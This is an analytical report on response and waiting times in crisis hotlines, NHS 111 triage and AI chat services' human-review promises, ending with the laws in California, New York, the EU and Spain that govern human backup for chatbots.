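Young LGBTQ+ people who contacted 988 could choose a dedicated service until July 2025, when its federal money ran out and it closed. In its last full month, it answered about 8% of all 988 contacts. KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reports that the service is running again and that people quickly returned to it.

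### A faster line for veterans

The Veterans Crisis Line, which callers can reach through 988, performs much better. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 the line answered 99% of about 1.07 million calls, after an average of 8.6 seconds. Staff answered 99% of calls within 20 seconds, against a goal of 95%. Answered texts got a response after an average of 27 seconds, and 85% got one within 45 seconds.

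The 34-second average for 988 doesn't show what share of its callers got an answer within 20 seconds. Even the veterans' figures leave out how long the slowest 15% of texters waited and how waits changed overnight.

The difference probably comes from staffing and organisation. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs its line as one service with 1,149 responders, who each handle an average of roughly 1,100 contacts a year, or five a day over about 220 working days. The 988 network depends on hundreds of separate employers with uneven funding, and it handles about five times as many calls. A larger service should find it easier to keep waits short, so size doesn't explain why the veterans' line is faster. GAO cautions that the two services' figures may not be directly comparable, but different definitions can't easily explain a gap between 27 seconds and several minutes for texts.

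### Ways to shorten waits for texts

One option is to have each counsellor use the pauses between messages to handle several conversations at once, but this has drawbacks. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes GAO's findings about the veterans' line for 2021 to 2024. Responders handling two or more conversations took close to a minute on average to first reply to a text, compared with less than 30 seconds when they had only one. People who shared a responder were also more likely to give up. Responders probably take on extra conversations when the line is busy, so some of the delay may come from the busy period itself. By 2025, only 5% of the line's texts and 7% of its chats involved a responder who was handling another conversation.

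Another option is to answer the people at greatest risk first. This suits text better than phone calls because texters usually describe the problem while they wait, so software can process their messages before a counsellor is free. Crisis Text Line, a separate US service, uses software to rank waiting texters by risk. The 988 Lifeline also has some information about risk before a chat begins, because people first answer a short survey, which includes a question about thoughts of suicide.

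Queueing formulas can estimate how putting high-risk texters first would affect waiting times. In an invented example, a text line has 20 counsellors who are busy 90% of the time, handle one person each and spend 53 minutes on each conversation. Under the assumptions behind Erlang C, texters would wait almost 15 minutes on average. If a tenth of them were at high risk and software put all of these first, the high-risk texters would wait about 1.6 minutes on average, while the average wait for everyone else would rise by less than a minute and a half, to about 16 minutes.

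The result depends on how well the software recognises risk. If it missed one in five high-risk texters, those people would wait about 16 minutes, longer than if the line had answered in order of arrival. The average for the whole high-risk group would be 4.4 minutes, still much better than 15, but it would hide the long waits of the people the software missed. The software could easily miss someone who opens with a casual message before mentioning a plan for suicide. A line that ranks texters therefore needs to keep checking new messages from people in the queue and to limit how long anyone can wait.

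### Harm from waiting

Some evidence suggests that 988 saves lives. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) describes a study of suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after the number launched. Deaths were 11% lower than projected, a difference of about 4,400, and 18% lower in the states that used 988 most. PolicyLab acknowledges that these data don't establish cause. States where people use the line heavily may also have better mental health care. KFF Health News reports that in a study of 988's predecessor, most suicidal callers interviewed afterwards said the call had helped stop them from killing themselves. Those interviews didn't include people who never reached a counsellor.

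Both findings concern the benefit of the line. If talking to a counsellor can prevent a suicide, some people who give up in the queue probably lose help they needed. But the findings don't establish whether an extra minute of waiting matters, or whether the danger rises sharply after a particular wait. The limits of two and five minutes before overflow are practical compromises, and officials didn't present them to GAO as safe waiting times.

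The 2024 surge may offer a way to study how waiting affects texters. Their average wait tripled between May and June for reasons that had little to do with any one texter's condition. Researchers could compare what happened to people who texted shortly before and during the surge, for instance by counting later emergency visits. They would have to allow for the advertising, which may have attracted people at lower risk, and link contacts to medical records without breaking the confidentiality that makes people willing to use the line.

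## Service records from medical telephone and online triage

The person who answers a medical helpline may only work out who the caller needs to speak to, whereas the person who answers a crisis line is usually the one who helps. Callers to a medical helpline may therefore wait twice. England's NHS 111, a 24-hour line for urgent problems that are not emergencies, times the two waits separately.

### How a case reaches a clinician

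Most callers first speak to a call handler who isn't a clinician and follows prompts from a program called NHS Pathways. The program uses the caller's answers to recommend a next step, such as looking after the problem at home, seeing a GP or waiting for an ambulance. Some callers need to speak to a nurse or another clinician first. The handler either connects them while they hold (a warm transfer) or arranges for a clinician to call back.

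People aged five and over can also use NHS 111 online, where they answer questions on a website or app and may be told to book a call-back from a nurse (NHS, 2020). In that case, only software has assessed the patient before the nurse calls. The wait for a clinician therefore resembles a machine handing a case to an expert much more closely than the wait for someone to answer the phone does.

NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026) defines how providers time two waits. The first starts when the call joins the queue, after any recorded menu, and ends when a human picks up. The second starts when the handler's questions lead to the decision that the caller needs a clinician. It ends when clinical triage begins, if the call is a warm transfer, or otherwise when the clinician first tries to ring back.

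Suppose a caller queues for two minutes, spends ten answering the handler's questions and gets a call from a nurse 19 minutes later. The nurse has met a 20-minute limit, but the caller has waited 31 minutes to speak to a clinician. If the caller misses the nurse's call, the attempt still counts as on time, even if they don't speak for another hour.

### How quickly handlers answer

In the year to March 2026, NHS 111 received 19.9 million calls, and handlers took an average of 54 seconds to answer, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). About 3% of callers gave up in the queue. Clinicians spoke to the caller in 45% of triaged calls, or about 21,500 times a day. The year before, with almost the same number of calls, the average time to answer was 60 seconds, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2024/25* (2025).

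The 3% abandonment rate omits callers who left before joining the queue. Handlers answered 18.6 million calls and callers abandoned about 614,000, but nearly 700,000 more were counted as neither answered nor abandoned. The service counts a call as received before any local menu plays but counts it as abandoned only if the caller hangs up after joining the queue, so many of these callers probably hung up or went elsewhere during the recorded messages. If none of them reached a person, 6.6% of calls ended without the caller reaching one, though some callers may have got what they needed from a recording.

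Since April 2026, NHS England's standards have called for an average answer time within 20 seconds, with 95% of calls answered within two minutes and no more than 3% abandoned. The average answer time in 2025/26 was more than twice the 20-second limit, and the monthly figures since then have been worse. The figures for December and July in the table are provisional.

| Month | Calls a day | Answered within 60 s | Average wait | Abandoned |
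|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 52,200 | 86.8% | Not given | Not given |
| December 2025 | 61,000 | 76.0% | 84 s | 4.8% |
| February 2026 | 54,100 | 80.1% | 67 s | 3.8% |
| March 2026 | 54,100 | 78.1% | 80 s | 4.2% |
| May 2026 | 56,600 | 79.8% | 64 s | 3.4% |
| June 2026 | 54,900 | 75.0% | 81 s | 4.6% |
| July 2026 | 53,000 | 76.0% | 80 s | 4.6% |

NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026) shows that daily calls rose by 5% between June 2025 and June 2026, but the share of callers who waited more than a minute almost doubled, from 13% to 25%. The mean wait across all callers was 81 seconds, so that quarter must have waited between 2.4 and 5.4 minutes on average.

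A small rise in calls can lengthen waits this much when staff are already busy, but call volume can't be the whole explanation. Handlers answered faster in May 2026 than in June, although more people called in May. In NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, March 2026* (2026), the average wait is 13 seconds longer in March than in February, with the same number of calls a day. In NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)*, December's average wait is only 3 seconds longer than June's, with 11% more calls a day. July had the fewest calls a day of any 2026 month in the table from NHS England (2026), yet waits barely improved.

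Heat may have contributed in June. Hearnshaw (2026), in *National Ambulance Data*, describes near-record temperatures and record numbers of emergency department visits that month. But May was unusually hot too, so staffing, or how well shifts matched the busiest hours, could explain more of the difference.

Keeping staff has long been a problem. At six ambulance services in England and Wales, 46% of NHS 111 staff left in the three years to April 2024, and call handlers took an average of 31 days' sick leave in the final year. The figures come from the union Unison, which was campaigning for better pay, and appear in Healthcare Management's *Abuse and staff shortages causing NHS call handlers to quit*. Thirty-one days is about 14% of a working year of about 225 days, so a rota with 100 people present would need about 116 on the payroll to cover sickness alone.

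### December 2022 and March 2020

December 2022 was one of two far worse months for the service. As flu cases rose, it received 2.9 million calls, according to the Nuffield Trust's *NHS 111* (2025), a health think tank's analysis of official data. Handlers answered 54% of the calls, and callers abandoned 41%. Only one call in five got an answer within 60 seconds. In January 2023 the number of abandoned calls fell by about three quarters, to 287,000.

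Those figures still understate demand because they leave out callers who hung up before their call reached a provider. From June 2021 until 17 January 2023, callers almost always heard a national message that the service was busy, and NHS England estimates that about 10% of them hung up before reaching a provider. If that share applied in December 2022, people made about 3.2 million calls that month and handlers answered half of them.

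The Independent's *Almost four million calls to NHS 111 dropped amid long waits* gives an average answering time of 25 minutes for that December, from research commissioned by the Liberal Democrats, then an opposition party. The official abandonment figures support the report of long waits but don't confirm the average. If a fifth of answered callers got through within a minute, a 25-minute average would mean the rest waited more than half an hour on average.

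In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the health service directed people with symptoms across the country to a single number, NHS 111. This created a surge of almost 3 million calls. Handlers answered 1.4 million, and callers abandoned 1.1 million after waiting at least 30 seconds.

Winter surges in calls are predictable. *Nuffield Winter Insight Briefing 2* (Dayan, 2017) found that the service was prone to serious under-performance when calls jumped after Christmas and New Year. By December 2025 it was coping much better than in 2022, but it was also handling about a third fewer calls, which made its job easier.

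### How long patients wait for a clinician

NHS England's standard is for clinicians to reach at least 90% of people within the agreed time, which is 20 minutes for the most urgent group and depends on the case for everyone else.

NHS England's *Integrated urgent care* (2023) sets out a separate 90% standard for each group, an arrangement that lasted until at least 2023/24. The standard that applies from April 2026 combines the groups, so a provider can now meet it even if most of its urgent patients wait too long. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are due a clinician within 20 minutes. If clinicians reach 855 of the other 900 on time, they need to reach only 45 of the urgent 100 to achieve 90%. Providers still report the two groups separately, with the mean and 95th percentile wait for each, so NHS England can spot this. The key facts in its monthly notes cover the wait for a handler but not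 the wait for a clinician.

Online call-backs also count towards the standard, but one area left them out of its return because of problems with the data, according to NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement February 2024* (2024).

Wales runs its own 111 service, which received more than a million calls in a year. The Welsh Ambulance Service (2026) reported in March that clinicians had consistently rung back more than 90% of the highest-priority patients within an hour. The callback measures for the next two priority groups are two and four hours. Performance for lower-priority patients had worsened in the months before the report, and some were waiting many hours.

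The number of highest-priority calls had risen, so everyone else in the priority queue had more people ahead of them. The managers were still investigating the causes but noted that clinicians were completing more reviews than ever, so slower work is an unlikely explanation.

Most telehealth services that monitor or advise patients have to decide when to start timing a response. The Falls Desk, a pilot in Wales that opened on 12 November 2025, starts at the patient's first call. Its clinicians use phone or video to advise people who have fallen and to help their companions get them off the floor safely. By the end of December it had handled about 1,465 incidents and given advice in 1,197. In 971 of these, the patient got advice within two hours of dialling 999, which is 81% of those who received advice and 66% of all incidents. The Welsh Ambulance Service doesn't report the median wait or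 the longest waits.

### Nights, weekends and bank holidays

NHS 111 is busiest when many other services are closed, since one of its main jobs is to direct people to out-of-hours GPs. But NHS England collects its figures weekly and monthly, not hourly.

Consultants found that the Welsh service's 190 full-time-equivalent call handlers were enough only for an abandonment rate of 10% to 15%, against a nominal target of under 5%. Hiring another 22, a 12% increase, would meet the target and cut abandonment by at least half. But the consultants warned that even 212 handlers couldn't cover the hourly, daily and weekly peaks, particularly on bank holidays. The service had no money to hire more handlers in 2026/27, so it was redrawing its shifts to match demand more closely.

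The Welsh rate also leaves out callers who hang up within 60 seconds, a longer cut-off than the 30 seconds Georgia adopted for its crisis line.

*In full*, an old report in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, includes a headline about an 11-hour wait for a call-back over one Easter. It also says that a London provider told NHS England that a call took 30 minutes to answer, but later corrected this to 13 minutes and 18 seconds. A single typing error can change the longest recorded wait more easily than any other figure, so extreme waits should be checked before anyone relies on them.

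### When cautious triage sends too many cases

Triage software can't examine patients, so there is good reason to design it to err on the side of referral. Referring a healthy person uses a few minutes of a clinician's time, while missing a heart attack could be fatal. But each unnecessary referral also makes other patients wait longer, and these delays grow quickly when clinicians are busy.

In an invented example, ten clinicians share 45 cases an hour and each case takes 12 minutes, so the clinicians are busy 90% of the time. Under the assumptions behind Erlang C, the mean wait is 8 minutes if they take cases in order. If the software becomes slightly more cautious and sends 5% more cases, the mean wait rises to almost 18 minutes.

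Most services put urgent cases first. With m clinicians, a total offered load of a, an offered load of u from urgent cases, and C again the chance of finding everyone busy, the mean waits are:

Urgent wait = C × handling time / (m − u)

Other wait = urgent wait × m/(m − a)

| Software's behaviour | Cases an hour | Marked urgent | Mean wait, urgent | Mean wait, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 45 | 20% | 1.0 min | 10 min |
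| Sends 5% more, all non-urgent | 47.25 | 19% | 1.2 min | 22 min |
| Sends 5% more, marks half urgent | 47.25 | 50% | 1.8 min | 33 min |
| Sends 5% more, marks all urgent | 47.25 | 100% | 18 min | None left |

Giving urgent patients priority keeps their waits short until the software marks nearly everyone urgent. Before then, the longer waits fall mainly on the other patients, including anyone whose urgent problem the software has missed.

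Marking more cases urgent also has a benefit, because it should catch more of the truly urgent ones. Suppose ten cases an hour are truly urgent and the original rule misses one of them. The ten wait 1.9 minutes on average, but the missed patient waits about 10 minutes in the slow queue. If the software marks half of all cases urgent and misses none, truly urgent patients wait 1.8 minutes on average, but the other patients wait more than three times as long as before. Whether this is better overall depends on how many more truly urgent cases the software catches and how safely the other patients can wait.

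Small changes like these occur in practice. In June 2026, callers spoke to a clinician in 45.5% of triaged calls in England, compared with 44.2% a year earlier. Calls also rose by 5%, so clinicians had about 8% more conversations if handlers triaged the same share of calls. A team with spare time could absorb the increase, but the ten clinicians in the example would need another colleague to keep waits the same.

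Triage outcomes also vary widely by area. A Health Service Journal analysis, summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *111 callers eight times more likely to abandon calls in some areas*, compared NHS 111 providers over the first nine months of the current data set, which began in April 2021. In north-east England, 15.7% of answered calls led to an ambulance recommendation, against 7.7% at the London Ambulance Service. Older or sicker callers may account for part of the gap, but its size suggests that the same symptoms could lead to different advice in different areas.

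#### Clinicians who check the software's advice

In England, clinicians review first assessments to correct for excessive caution. When the first assessment recommends an ambulance in one of the two less urgent categories, a clinician is supposed to step in remotely in at least 95% of cases, up from 75% in 2023/24. The standard for people sent to emergency treatment centres used to be 50%. A combined standard of 80% now covers both groups.

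These checks can prevent many unnecessary journeys. In three Welsh health boards, clinicians reassess certain patients whom the 111 service would otherwise send to an emergency department. They reassessed 3,370 in December 2025. Samples of cases suggested that more than three quarters of patients avoided the emergency department. The Welsh Ambulance Service describes these patients as successfully managed, but records of where they went don't show whether they all did well afterwards.

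The checks reduce the load on ambulances and hospitals but give clinicians more work, often the same kind of clinicians who make the call-backs. Whether a check delays the patient depends on how the service arranges it. In north-west England, ambulances took an average of 1 hour 40 minutes to reach patients in the more urgent of those two categories in 2025/26. With waits that long, a clinician who rings within half an hour doesn't delay the patient if the ambulance request keeps its place in the queue. If the request can't join the queue until a clinician has approved it, the time spent waiting for the clinician is added to the wait for the ambulance.

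From April 2026, NHS England is also collecting data on what patients are advised to do after these checks, which should show how often clinicians overrule the first assessment. If clinicians rarely overrule it in some group of cases, the service could stop checking that group and use the time for call-backs.

In Wales, nearly 60% of 999 calls now get a remote clinical assessment, up from about 30% a year earlier. Over 2025/26, the service added the equivalent of 12 full-time generalist clinicians for these assessments. It planned to combine the clinicians who handle 111 and 999 cases into one team from spring 2026. Combining them should shorten waits overall and let the sickest patients go first, whichever number they dialled. It could also put 111 callers with minor problems behind a longer line of 999 callers, so waits for the lowest-priority group are the most important to track.

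### Whether automation frees staff

Automation can also shorten the queue by resolving some cases without a clinician. If software safely resolved a tenth of the cases in the example, the ten clinicians would receive 40.5 an hour and the mean wait would fall from 8 minutes to under 3.

The gain is smaller if the software resolves only easy cases. If those cases would have taken a clinician 6 minutes instead of 12, removing them would cut the clinicians' work by 5% and reduce the mean wait to just under 5 minutes. The remaining cases would be harder on average, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators.

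In Wales, a triage tool lets call takers direct simpler cases to the right service without involving a clinician. The 111 website also has a chatbot that answers enquiries immediately. It had nearly 30,000 interactions in the five months to December 2025, or about 200 a day, compared with more than 2,700 phone calls a day. The Welsh Ambulance Service reports strong uptake, but it doesn't say how many chatbot users would otherwise have phoned, or how many phoned anyway. Some users asked for smoother escalation, which suggests that getting from the chatbot to a person was not always easy.

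The service was also due to replace its online symptom checkers in June 2026 and link them to the tool that call takers use. It hoped the new checkers would send fewer people to the 111 phone line. But calls could increase if the new checkers are more cautious and more people use them, even if each user finds them quicker than phoning.

### What happens to people who wait

The Welsh Ambulance Service mentions patients who cancelled an ambulance after a long delay and made their own way to an emergency department. Other callers ring again, which lengthens the queue and can make one worsening illness look like several minor ones.

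Coroners have described the most serious failures. In England, a coroner who investigates a death and sees a risk of further deaths must report it to an organisation that could act. The North West Ambulance Service, which answered 2.1 million NHS 111 calls in 2025/26, received five such reports that year across all its work. Three concerned cases that stalled between one service and another, or between a promise of help and its arrival:

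- A patient with gastroenteritis made several calls to NHS 111 and 999 over four days. Call handlers got no alert about the earlier calls, and nobody was notified when another agency failed to act on a call it had been passed.
- A 13-year-old had a group A streptococcal infection. After a 111 call, no system prompted staff to ring back when the ambulance was running far later than the caller had been told.
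- A patient's mental health was getting worse, and the ambulance service passed the 999 call to a local out-of-hours provider. It was unclear how the provider should return the case if it couldn't reach the patient.

Five reports can't show how common such failures are, and a coroner's concern doesn't establish that a faster response would have saved the patient. More staff would not necessarily have fixed these problems. In each case, a service could have believed it had handed the patient on while nobody was actively looking after them. An alarm that runs until someone confirms contact with the patient would detect this. NHS England's call-back clock would not, because it stops at the first attempt to ring.

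## What AI chat services and the law promise about human backup

A chat service can promise human help without employing anyone who gives it. The promise may mean any of four things:

- Showing a hotline number. The service displays details of a crisis line, and the user has to make contact.
- Connecting the user live. The service transfers the user to a person, who answers while they wait.
- Reviewing a conversation. Software flags something worrying, and a member of staff reads it and decides what to do. The reviewer may never speak to the user.
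- Alerting someone else. The service tells a parent, or a contact the user has chosen, that something may be wrong.

Each kind of backup has a delay at a different point. A service can display a crisis line's number instantly, but a distressed user then has to decide to call and wait for an answer. With a live connection, the user doesn't have to decide to call but still has to wait. A flagged conversation may wait in a queue until a reviewer is free. Someone who receives an alert has to notice it, contact the user and work out what is wrong.

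### OpenAI's reviewers and alerts

In sensitive conversations, OpenAI's ChatGPT may show a local helpline, such as 988 in the United States, and encourage the user to contact it. A small team of trained reviewers also decides whether to alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the alerts for teenagers. Adults have had a similar feature since May 2026. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and explains it in a help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

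| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conversations | Teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's | Adults with a personal account who choose to enrol |
| What can prompt an alert | A serious self-harm concern, or a ban for conversations about violence | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Who receives it | One linked parent or guardian | One adult, who must first accept the role |
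| Who reviews it first | Trained staff | Trained staff |
| Stated review time | None | A goal of under one hour |

In its May announcement, OpenAI writes that "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour". The help page, as worded in August 2026, gives no target time. It also describes the trigger as talk of suicide, which is narrower than the self-harm mentioned in the announcement. OpenAI doesn't state in either document how many reviewers there are, whether they work overnight or how often they meet the one-hour goal.

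It is also unclear whether the hour is an average or a limit. If reviewers handled 90 of 100 flagged conversations in 20 minutes each and the other ten in six hours each, the average would still be 54 minutes.

The one-hour goal also covers only part of the delay. If a user writes about suicide at 1 a.m., the software may flag the conversation at 1:02 and a reviewer may meet the goal by deciding at 1:55. The text message may go out a minute later, but if the contact is asleep and doesn't read it until 7 a.m., nobody checks on the user for six hours.

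OpenAI advises users to choose someone they can usually reach, warns that the contact may not be available straight away, and states that the feature is "not an emergency service". Each account can have only one contact, so there is no backup if that person is asleep or on a plane. The contact also starts with very little situation awareness. To protect the user's privacy, the alert gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way. It includes no part of the conversation, so a friend who rings back doesn't know whether the user described a plan.

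Before a reviewer looks at a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start talking to that person. If the user sees no such message, the conversation has not gone to a reviewer and the contact won't be notified, so the user doesn't have to guess whether help might be coming. The warning could also prompt them to contact the person themselves, which would be faster than any review, though it might make some people stop writing openly.

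Parental alerts may be slower. When the alerts launched in autumn 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents could expect one hours after the software flagged a conversation. The one-hour goal for Trusted Contact might mean that reviewers have become faster since then, but OpenAI has not set that goal for parental alerts. The alerts are on by default once a parent and teenager link their accounts. Either can end the link at any time, and the parent gets a notification if the teenager does.

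### Chatbot laws in California and New York

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Under the protocol, users who express suicidal thoughts must receive a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol.

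The referral duty requires an operator to show a number. The operator can comply without employing any reviewers, and even if nobody answers. The law does set a time interval, but it applies to reminders for children. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a chatbot must remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notices they issued. The count will be hard to interpret because it won't show how many people received a notice or how many of them called a crisis line. A total of 200,000 could mean one notice each to 200,000 people or ten each to 20,000. A rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become more sensitive.

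To find out whether referrals work, an operator would need to track what users do after receiving one. It could count how many users pressed a button to call, and a crisis line could ask callers where they found the number. Matching the two sets of records would show how many people gave up before reaching a counsellor. It would also link a named person's chat account to a call about suicide. That is a serious privacy risk, so the two organisations would probably have to share only totals.

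A California Legislature analysis of one version of the bill describes broader duties. Operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and an independent auditor would have regularly checked their compliance. The detection counts would have been useful because comparing them with the number of notices would show how often the software recognised a danger but failed to refer the user. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), a law firm's summary of the signed act, lists the number of notices and the protocols among the items operators must report.

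California returned to audits a year later, in September 2026, when the governor signed legislation requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the same month's package also limits chatbot sessions. Such an audit checks whether a company has complied with the law, so it will reveal slow human responses only if the law, or the company's own risk assessment, treats slowness as a failure.

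New York's law of October 2026 instead bans features. From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer children a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post based on the bill, explains that the ban also protects users whose age the company hasn't checked, and that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The definition covers much more than products sold as companions. A customer-service bot is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so a shop's assistant that will also chat about a user's loneliness may be covered. Banning harmful behaviour could reduce the number of conversations that need a person, but it doesn't provide a person for the rest.

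### Capable overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

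Neither provision sets a response time. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify someone remotely from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This requirement slows the human response to make it more accurate.

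A regulator could still read the text as requiring prompt oversight. Oversight must be effective and suit the system's risks, and a reviewer who reads an alarm the next morning can hardly oversee a system that can do harm within minutes. But the regulator would have to argue this case by case, and a company couldn't know in advance how quickly its reviewers must respond.

The stop function also suits conversations poorly. Article 14 requires a way to halt the system in a safe state. A machine tool or a car in a parking bay can be safe when stopped. But if a chatbot stops replying to someone who is suicidal, that person may be left alone in a crisis, so the chatbot has no minimal risk condition of its own. The nearest equivalent is to keep the user talking until a human has answered.

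Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In June 2026 the EU approved a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product. It won't cover chatbots outside those classes.

### Spain's three-minute rule

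Spain has set a time limit in minutes. Its customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), bans companies from using bots or answering machines as the only way to get help. Customers must be able to request a person at any point, and that person must answer in real time and have suitable training.

The time limit is ambiguous. Companies must meet 95% of requests for a person, "on average", in less than three minutes. This could mean that 95% of customers over the whole period must each reach someone within three minutes. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the limit in roughly those terms. The wording could also mean that the average wait of the fastest 95% must be under three minutes.

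The two readings can give opposite results. Suppose that of 100 customers, 80 wait one minute, 15 wait ten minutes and five wait an hour. The company fails on the first reading because only 80% got through within three minutes. It passes on the second because the 95 customers with the shortest waits waited an average of (80 × 1 + 15 × 10)/95, or 2.4 minutes. Neither reading limits how long the other five wait.

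Companies measure their performance once a year across the whole country, which can also hide long waits at night. A company that answered every daytime request promptly could leave all its overnight customers waiting an hour and still comply, if overnight requests made up no more than 5% of the total.

The rest of the law closes several of the gaps that appear in other services' figures:

- The three minutes start when the customer requests a person. A phone call also counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and request a person, which stops companies from counting a recorded greeting.
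- A company can't disconnect a customer because the wait has become too long.
- A customer who is unhappy with the first person can request a supervisor. If no supervisor is free within three minutes, the company can call back, but it has to do so on the same working day.
- Support must be open whenever the company trades. For an online business, that means whenever customers can buy something, which may be all night.
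- When a fault hits many customers of a water, energy or telecoms company at once, the company has to update all of them together through its digital channels. This should remove many identical requests from the queue.
- Each year an accredited auditor checks the company's figures, which may not differ from the true values by more than 5%. The company must publish the audit.

The law covers basic services such as energy and transport, along with large companies that sell to consumers. Those companies have twelve months to adapt. The period began in December 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* (2025), so nobody yet has a full year of audited results. Banks and insurers have their own rules, which require them to answer calls as soon as their staff and equipment allow.

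The Spanish law would seem to cover a large AI company that sells subscriptions in Spain. But it protects people as customers with questions or complaints about something they bought. A subscriber disputing a bill could insist on a person within minutes, and may therefore have a better claim to a prompt human answer than one who tells the chatbot about wanting to die, which is not a customer-service request.

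### Whether the law should set a time

Legislators have good reason not to set fixed response times in a law as broad as the AI Act, because human backup serves different purposes. A driver has seconds to respond, while someone contesting an automated loan decision may be able to wait a week, so any single limit would be far too long for some systems and pointless for others.

Fixed targets also encourage companies to meet the number and neglect its purpose. Georgia improved its crisis line's reported figures partly by changing which hang-ups counted, and England stops timing a call-back when a nurse dials, even if the patient doesn't pick up. A reviewer under pressure to decide within minutes could dismiss every flag. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a related problem with checklists. An inspector can easily confirm that staff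 have had training and that a stop button exists, but a system could pass both checks and still leave people at risk. No checklist could cover every case.

The other objection is cost, which is a bigger problem for small services because they need more staff per case than large ones to keep waits equally short. To avoid the expense, a small chat service might drop human review and just display a hotline number, which California's law would allow. Its users would then be worse off than if they had a slow reviewer.

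These are strong arguments against one number for everyone, but weaker arguments against having any number. Without one, a company that says it strives to respond within an hour keeps its word however long it takes. Users can't compare services, managers can't calculate how many staff they need, and a regulator learns of slow responses only after someone has been harmed. Regulators have set numbers for narrow tasks. A Level 3 car normally has to wait ten seconds for its driver to take over, and California gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer emergency officials.

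Audits deal with much of the gaming if the law also sets the definitions, as Spain's does for what counts as an answered call. Spain also partly addresses the objection about cost by exempting small companies that don't provide basic services and letting some of the smaller companies it does cover run their audits every two years.

For AI chat services, the best compromise is probably to let each company choose its own time limit for human review, but require it to state the limit, publish its results and have them audited. A small service could then promise review by the next morning, as long as it told users so. Companies might all choose limits that are easy to meet, but a regulator could set a minimum standard later, once the published results show what is achievable.

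### Turning a vague promise into a measurable one

Take an invented service that tells users "our trained team reviews worrying conversations promptly". Its software flags ten conversations an hour, day and night, and a review takes six minutes on average. A measurable version of the promise might read:

*A trained reviewer will decide what to do within 20 minutes in 95% of cases, at every hour of the day. If conversations arrive at up to five times the usual rate, the reviewer will decide within 30 minutes in 90% of cases. If nobody has decided after 30 minutes, we will tell you so, offer to connect you to a crisis line and alert your chosen contact.*

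The clock has to start when the software flags the conversation and stop when the reviewer has decided and any alert has gone out. If it stopped when a reviewer opened the file, staff could open each file immediately and read it later.

Ten six-minute reviews an hour would keep one reviewer fully busy, which is an offered load of one. Under the assumptions behind Erlang C, two reviewers would decide about 92% of cases within 20 minutes, which isn't quite enough. Three would reach 96%. More staff would barely help, because about 4% of reviews take longer than 20 minutes even with no wait. To promise a shorter time, the company would have to make reviews quicker, for example by giving reviewers a summary of the conversation, and then check that the reviewers weren't missing things.

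Keeping three reviewers on duty at all times takes 26,280 hours a year, so the company needs 15 reviewers if each works about 1,800 hours. A single reviewer overnight would have no spare time, and the queue would tend to grow until morning, which is why the promise applies at every hour. The company should publish a separate figure for each hour of the day. With ten flags an hour, each figure would be based on about 300 cases a month, enough to show whether it is worse at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m.

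Suppose that news of a celebrity's suicide raises the rate to 50 flags an hour. Three reviewers can finish only 30 an hour, so after two hours 40 conversations are waiting, and the newest will wait about 80 minutes. If three reserves log on within half an hour, only about ten conversations are waiting. Six people can finish 60 an hour, so the longest wait is roughly ten minutes, plus the time for the review itself. The reserves should already be awake, perhaps in another time zone. No time limit would apply in hours when flags exceed five times the usual rate, but the company should still include those hours in its published results, because that is when the most people are waiting.

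On an ordinary day, about two of the 240 flagged conversations would reach 30 minutes without a decision. The company would then, as a fallback, send alerts that nobody had checked, and some would frighten a friend or relative needlessly. That seems acceptable for two cases a day if users agree to it when they sign up and the message makes clear that no one has reviewed it. In a surge beyond the limit, hundreds of conversations could reach 30 minutes undecided, so the company might send unchecked alerts only for those its software rated most serious and offer everyone else the crisis line.

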